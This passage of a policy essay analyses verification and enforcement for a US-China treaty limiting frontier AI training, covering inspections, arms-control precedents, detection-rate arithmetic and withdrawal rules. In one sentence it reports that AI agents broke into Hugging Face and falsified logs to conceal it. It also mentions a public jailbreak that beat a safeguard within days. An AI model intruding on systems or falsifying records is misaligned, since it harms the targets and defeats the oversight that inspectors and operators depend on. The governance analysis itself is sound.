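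The American and British AI safety institutes have tested models together, publishing results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. But the two countries are close allies, and the companies had agreed to take part. For the United States and China, Sheehan suggests limited exchanges about how to test for dangerous capabilities, without waiting for a binding agreement. Their institutes could start by separately testing the same publicly downloadable model on harmless tasks and comparing the results. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, and any large difference in scores would show which parts of the procedure they needed to settle first.

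## Whether the United States and China would accept the limits and keep them

The United States and China would give up almost nothing by comparing test results for a public model. A binding limit on training would be a major sacrifice for both, because each would have to restrict its own companies and let its rival check that it had done so. In return, each would gain some assurance that the other was restricting its companies too.

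### What each side would trade

The United States and China would benefit fairly equally from the limits. The AI Frontiers commentary on whole-lab inspection points out that mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism or an AI system out of control would cause turmoil whichever country had built the system. Each government therefore benefits from the other's caution, even if it trusts its own companies completely.

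The limits would burden the two countries unequally. The United States would risk its lead, and its companies have more unpublished methods that could be exposed. China would give up its chance to overtake the United States. Most leading Chinese developers already publish their models' parameters, but ChinaTalk (2026) notes that they keep their training data and code private. A limit on training data would expose that data.

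China might ask for access to chips in return. More licenses for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it can legally buy, would probably not be enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Lifting the new restrictions on renting chips abroad would be worth more to China, but China would then have more computing power if the agreement collapsed.

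Once both governments have signed, each will weigh the gain from cheating against the risk of getting caught. Let q be the chance that the other side catches a violation. If it does so early enough to cancel the gain, cheating doesn't pay as long as

penalty ÷ gain > (1 − q) ÷ q

If the other side finds out only afterwards, the cheater keeps the gain, and the penalty must be more than 1 ÷ q times that gain. The table applies both formulas to the detection rates calculated earlier for re-running segments of the example run. Its second row adds five insiders, each with a 2 per cent chance of reporting the violation.

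| Violation and check | Chance of catching it | Penalty needed if caught in time | Penalty needed if caught afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned text in 6 segments; 300 re-runs | 17% | 4.9 times the gain | 5.9 times |
| The same, plus five possible informants | 25% | 3 times | 4 times |
| Restricted text in 50 segments; 300 re-runs | 78% | 0.3 times | 1.3 times |
| The same; 600 re-runs | 95% | 0.05 times | 1.05 times |

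The last column is the realistic one for a ban on dangerous data, because someone could retrain a finished model on such data within hours, while a secret frontier training run takes months, which leaves time to stop it.

Finke assumes that the main penalty for a violation would be damage to the country's reputation. That might deter a government that expects a small gain, but probably not one that thinks a secret model would give it a decisive advantage. An agreement that relied on reputation would therefore need very high detection rates, which inspectors can achieve for large violations but not yet for small ones.

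### Opening the laboratories

Whole-lab inspection is meant to raise those rates by using people instead of new technology. The AI Frontiers proposal would give American and Chinese inspectors physical access to each other's frontier companies and data centers. The inspectors could also read, but not change, the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would see about as much as a company's head of security does, but could not operate anything.

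Companies already collect much of this material. According to the commentary, most of them record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data, and save logs of their experiments. Inspectors could use AI systems to search these records for possible violations, then question the staff involved. To enforce a ban on automated AI research, inspectors would first check whether the jobs using the most computing power were improving the company's models. They could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and prevent the agents from starting training runs.

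This access would fill several gaps left by other checks. Inspectors could ask why a company bought a particular training environment, and a nine-hour retraining job on a thousand chips should appear in the logs unless someone falsified them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A company with help from its government could presumably do it better. Inspectors who used the company's own AI agents to search its records would be relying on the systems they were there to check.

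According to AI Frontiers, the United States and China would sacrifice less by allowing this than it seems, because states can steal the secrets anyway. Researchers change jobs, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on company message boards. Foreign governments can bribe or threaten employees, break into networks, or plant spyware in hardware before a company receives it. A country that tried to race ahead would soon leak its methods to its rival.

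Much of this is plausible, but inspections could reveal more than theft does. An inspector could read all of a company's files and ask its engineers which experiments had failed and why, while a spy gets only some of the files and may not know which ones matter. American companies would lose more, since they are ahead. If better methods explain the whole of a seven-month American lead, and algorithms cut the computing power needed by a factor of three each year, gaining those methods would be equivalent to having 3^(7/12), or about 1.9, times as many chips. A ceiling would limit how far China could use the methods while the agreement lasted, but China would still have them if the agreement ended.

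The theft argument also gets weaker as security improves, and an agreement would require better security because outsiders could otherwise easily steal a permitted model and retrain it beyond the limits. Companies would have to keep out everyone except inspectors from their main rival, and those inspectors would learn where the defenses were weak.

I find the argument more persuasive for a short emergency than for a permanent arrangement.

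A government might accept the loss of its companies' secrets if it feared losing control of AI within months, but it would have little reason to if it thought the danger was distant.

### What missile inspectors could check

AI Frontiers cites the American and Russian inspectors who entered each other's military bases and counted warheads as an encouraging precedent. The best-known resident inspectors worked under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. For 13 years, each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants.

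The American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, west of the Urals. The factory there had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still built the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. The Soviet inspectors lived near a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. Both teams worked at the factory gates and along the fence, where they checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile or stage. At Votkinsk, the Americans could also X-ray missile canisters and open up to eight a year. Neither team had the right to walk through the production halls.

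A missile has a fixed size, leaves the factory through a gate and cannot be copied. INF inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one without learning much about how either was built. AI chips have some of the same advantages, so counting them is the part of an AI agreement most like the INF inspections. Training data and finished models are different. Inspectors have to read the data or trust software that does, and a model can be sent out of a building over a network.

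Ability is even harder to judge, and the INF Treaty ended in a dispute about it. The United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond 500 kilometers. Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometers and displayed one, but looking at a missile does not show how far it can fly. The United States withdrew in 2019. A missile's range is much more clearly defined than skill at AI research, yet the two governments had no agreed way to settle the dispute.

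The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for inspecting private companies. If one member demands a challenge inspection, the state under inspection may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers, as long as it tries to satisfy the inspectors in other ways. American law lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The same protections for sensitive material would not work at an AI company, because nearly all the evidence is on the computers.

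### Less intrusive checks

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) look for arrangements that both countries could accept. The Safe AI Forum published the paper, which has Chinese and Western co-authors and examines how to turn goals for governing AI into specific claims that someone can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The table matches each approach to methods covered earlier.

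| Approach | Example | What the rival could learn | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Evaluators inside the company read records and question staff | Research plans and methods | Training environments; automated AI research |
| Proof | A data commitment with partial re-runs at a trusted site, or a cryptographic proof | Whether a stated claim is true | Data limits on declared runs |
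| Infrastructure | Security features or recording devices on chips | How the chips were used | Total FLOP; large undeclared runs |

Proof reveals the least information, but it only works for claims the parties have defined precisely. The claim that a model contains no dangerous knowledge of virology is too vague to prove, but a developer might be able to prove that it ran an agreed classifier on a committed dataset, removed everything the classifier flagged and trained on the rest. Infrastructure can also cover undeclared computing. Oversight can deal with vague questions, such as what a research project is for, which is also why it reveals so much. A data limit would probably need proof for pre-training and some oversight for reinforcement learning.

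The proof approach has drawn some Chinese interest. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. That is true of simple claims, but not yet of a whole frontier training run. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes combining technical checks on a narrow set of claims with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. This seems more realistic than waiting for one perfect method.

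Neither country would trust a verification device designed entirely by the other, but developing one jointly could reveal sensitive information or help a rival's weapons programs. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) weighs such risks and finds that verification methods may be one of the more suitable subjects for cooperation. Shih and colleagues stress that the methods differ in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

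Another obstacle is that China has no frontier-AI evaluator with real authority, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, so American testers would lack an obvious counterpart. The paper predicts that several layers of cooperation will develop, rather than a single arms-control treaty. Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country works on the safety of its own systems. This would build the necessary expertise but would not assure either government that the other was complying.

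### What the two governments have agreed

Official talks have produced a communication channel but no limit on training. Trump and Xi made AI safety talks one of the main results of their May 2026 summit in Beijing. In September they agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents and on further talks. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the new dialogue would meet by November.

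Bessent said on 10 November, before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared testing methods could eventually support a capability threshold, but exchanging them does not oblige anyone to stop training.

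Even the incident channel needs a threshold for which incidents to share. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. One might be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If American and Chinese officials can agree on such a list and use it, they will have some practice for the harder task of defining a dangerous ability before it causes harm.

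Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump announced the "joint guardrails" the next day. KJZZ describes this as a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China. The two leaders' understanding about military AI is no firmer than the guardrails, because, as Udinmwen points out, the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

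Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists those restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington as threats to the improved relationship. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees an opportunity to cooperate on the most dangerous risks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

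The voluntary accord between six American companies and the White House does little to show whether the United States and China would accept limits and keep them. Its external auditors and board committees might produce records that foreign inspectors could one day use, but the companies have made no commitments to China.

### China's draft export rules

China's draft export controls of 16 October include more of the elements a training limit would need. According to ChinaTalk, companies would need a license to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 FLOP of training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety. According to the Straits Times account mentioned earlier, however, a large or highly ranked model would be covered only if it was also trained on "important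 data", so its training data would help determine whether the rule applies.

Which Chinese models a treaty would cover depends heavily on whether it measures training operations or parameters. No released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October, and the largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25, but four Chinese models already had more than 2 trillion parameters. Many Chinese developers build models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token, so the models can be very large without taking many operations to train. A treaty based on FLOP alone would be more lenient toward such models than China's own regulators would be.

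The top-ten condition is a poor basis for a safety limit. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often disagree. A model could also fall out of the top ten because better ones appeared, without becoming any less dangerous.

Because the rules cover only exports, a company could train a model of any size on important data and use it freely inside China. Installing the model on computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreign customers use it through a website would not, according to The Straits Times. Technology that is already public would be exempt.

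The draft could even hinder inspections. It would require licenses for source code, saved copies of models and training methods, all of which whole-lab inspection would show to Americans. American export law poses a similar problem because it treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, so an agreement would need an exemption in both countries. But the draft has already made companies register their exports of the listed technologies, which suggests that Beijing can quickly make them report on their models.

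### When one side suspects cheating

The vetoes in the MIRI draft would let either country block a finding that it had cheated. Under the INF Treaty, the parties could raise complaints in a joint commission, but the commission could not impose a ruling, and each government reached its own verdict. Experts from other countries could establish the facts and leave the response to the two governments. But they would need to see evidence that both governments would want to keep from them.

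The response to an apparent breach should depend on how strong the evidence is and who broke the rule. In the earlier example, a suspiciously high virology score meant about a 30 per cent chance of a breach. Treating every such score as proof would punish about seven honest developers for every three guilty ones. The table lists suggested responses.

| Finding | Possible response |
|---|---|
| A model scores unexpectedly high on a restricted subject | Inspectors examine the records; training continues |
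| A re-run segment does not match the developer's records | Inspectors repeat it on other chips and pause the run if the mismatch remains |
| A declared run included banned data | The developer deletes the model and returns to the last clean copy |
| A company hid a training run | Its government stops the run, punishes the company and admits extra inspectors |
| A government hid a run or refuses inspection | The other government suspends some or all of its own limits |

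International law allows a party to a two-country treaty to suspend or end it, in whole or in part, after a serious breach by the other party. Partial suspension suits a training limit well. If China secretly trained a model beyond the limit, the United States could train up to the same level and no further. That would remove most of the advantage of cheating, but it would leave two dangerous models instead of one. Deleting China's model would be better, but nobody can prove that no copy remains.

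AI Frontiers suggests harsher measures if a country refuses or withdraws access, including export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers, corruption of training data and cyberattacks that damage chips. The commentary also warns that retaliatory sabotage could escalate into a wider conflict. Export controls are easier to reverse than sabotage, and a government can announce them in advance as the penalty for refusing inspection.

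### Leaving, and deciding when to stop

A country can also leave an agreement openly. Finke examined eight earlier agreements and found that none sets out criteria for ending the agreement itself. Their exit rules mostly cover a country that wants to leave before the goal has been met. The table compares some of these rules with two proposals for AI.

| Agreement | Notice | Condition for leaving |
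|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | None after about 14 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| START, 1991 | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 1 year | None after the first 3 years |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | The country helps to certify that it cannot build dangerous AI |
| Finke's recommendation | 4 months | Extraordinary events |

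A clause that allows withdrawal only over extraordinary events does little to keep a country in a treaty, because each country decides for itself which events qualify. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Many states still do not accept North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as valid, but their objections did not stop it from building nuclear weapons.

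Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal because the fastest frontier data center took that long to build. If a country outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips to compete, members would need to leave in time to stay ahead. Without such an outsider, he would not include a withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues worry more about members racing each other after one leaves. Besides longer notice, they suggest using chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses, or placing key data centers in third countries that could seize them. Either measure would make leaving much harder, but a government unsure about the agreement would be less likely to sign it.

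Notice of withdrawal gives less protection under a data limit than under a capability limit. In the earlier example, a developer at the trigger level needed about six months to reach the capability threshold. With four months' notice, the other country would have ten months' warning, or six if testers had missed half of the model's ability. Under a data limit, the departing country could restore the missing knowledge within days, so the other country would have little more than four months' warning.

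Finke recommends that the agreement last for a fixed term of five years. During that time, a new organization would work out the conditions under which AI development could safely speed up again. The conditions would have to address AI systems acting outside human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

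Finke would leave the conditions for relaxing the limits until later, so that countries could sign without first defining safety. His precedent is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised to study the problem before they agreed on binding cuts. Because AI moves faster, he would impose the limits at the start.

A country that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the limits to expire. Making them continue by default would prevent this, but it would let a country that wanted permanent limits block any end to them. A fixed FLOP ceiling would also become less restrictive over the five years. At the threefold annual gain assumed earlier, a training run at the ceiling would by then achieve what today takes 243 (3^5) times as much computing power.

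Good conditions for lifting the limits will be hard to write. Finke describes a safeguard that paid testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Counting harmful incidents would be simpler, but a country that wanted to keep the limits could stage some, and a lack of incidents with restricted models would be weak evidence that stronger ones are safe.

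Finke developed this plan for a ceiling on computing power, which needs relaxing because computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. He thinks a limit on dangerous abilities might not need such conditions, since it would restrict only systems people had reason to fear. But he still prefers a computing ceiling with an agreed way to relax it, because nobody has yet defined ability levels that a determined developer could not get around.
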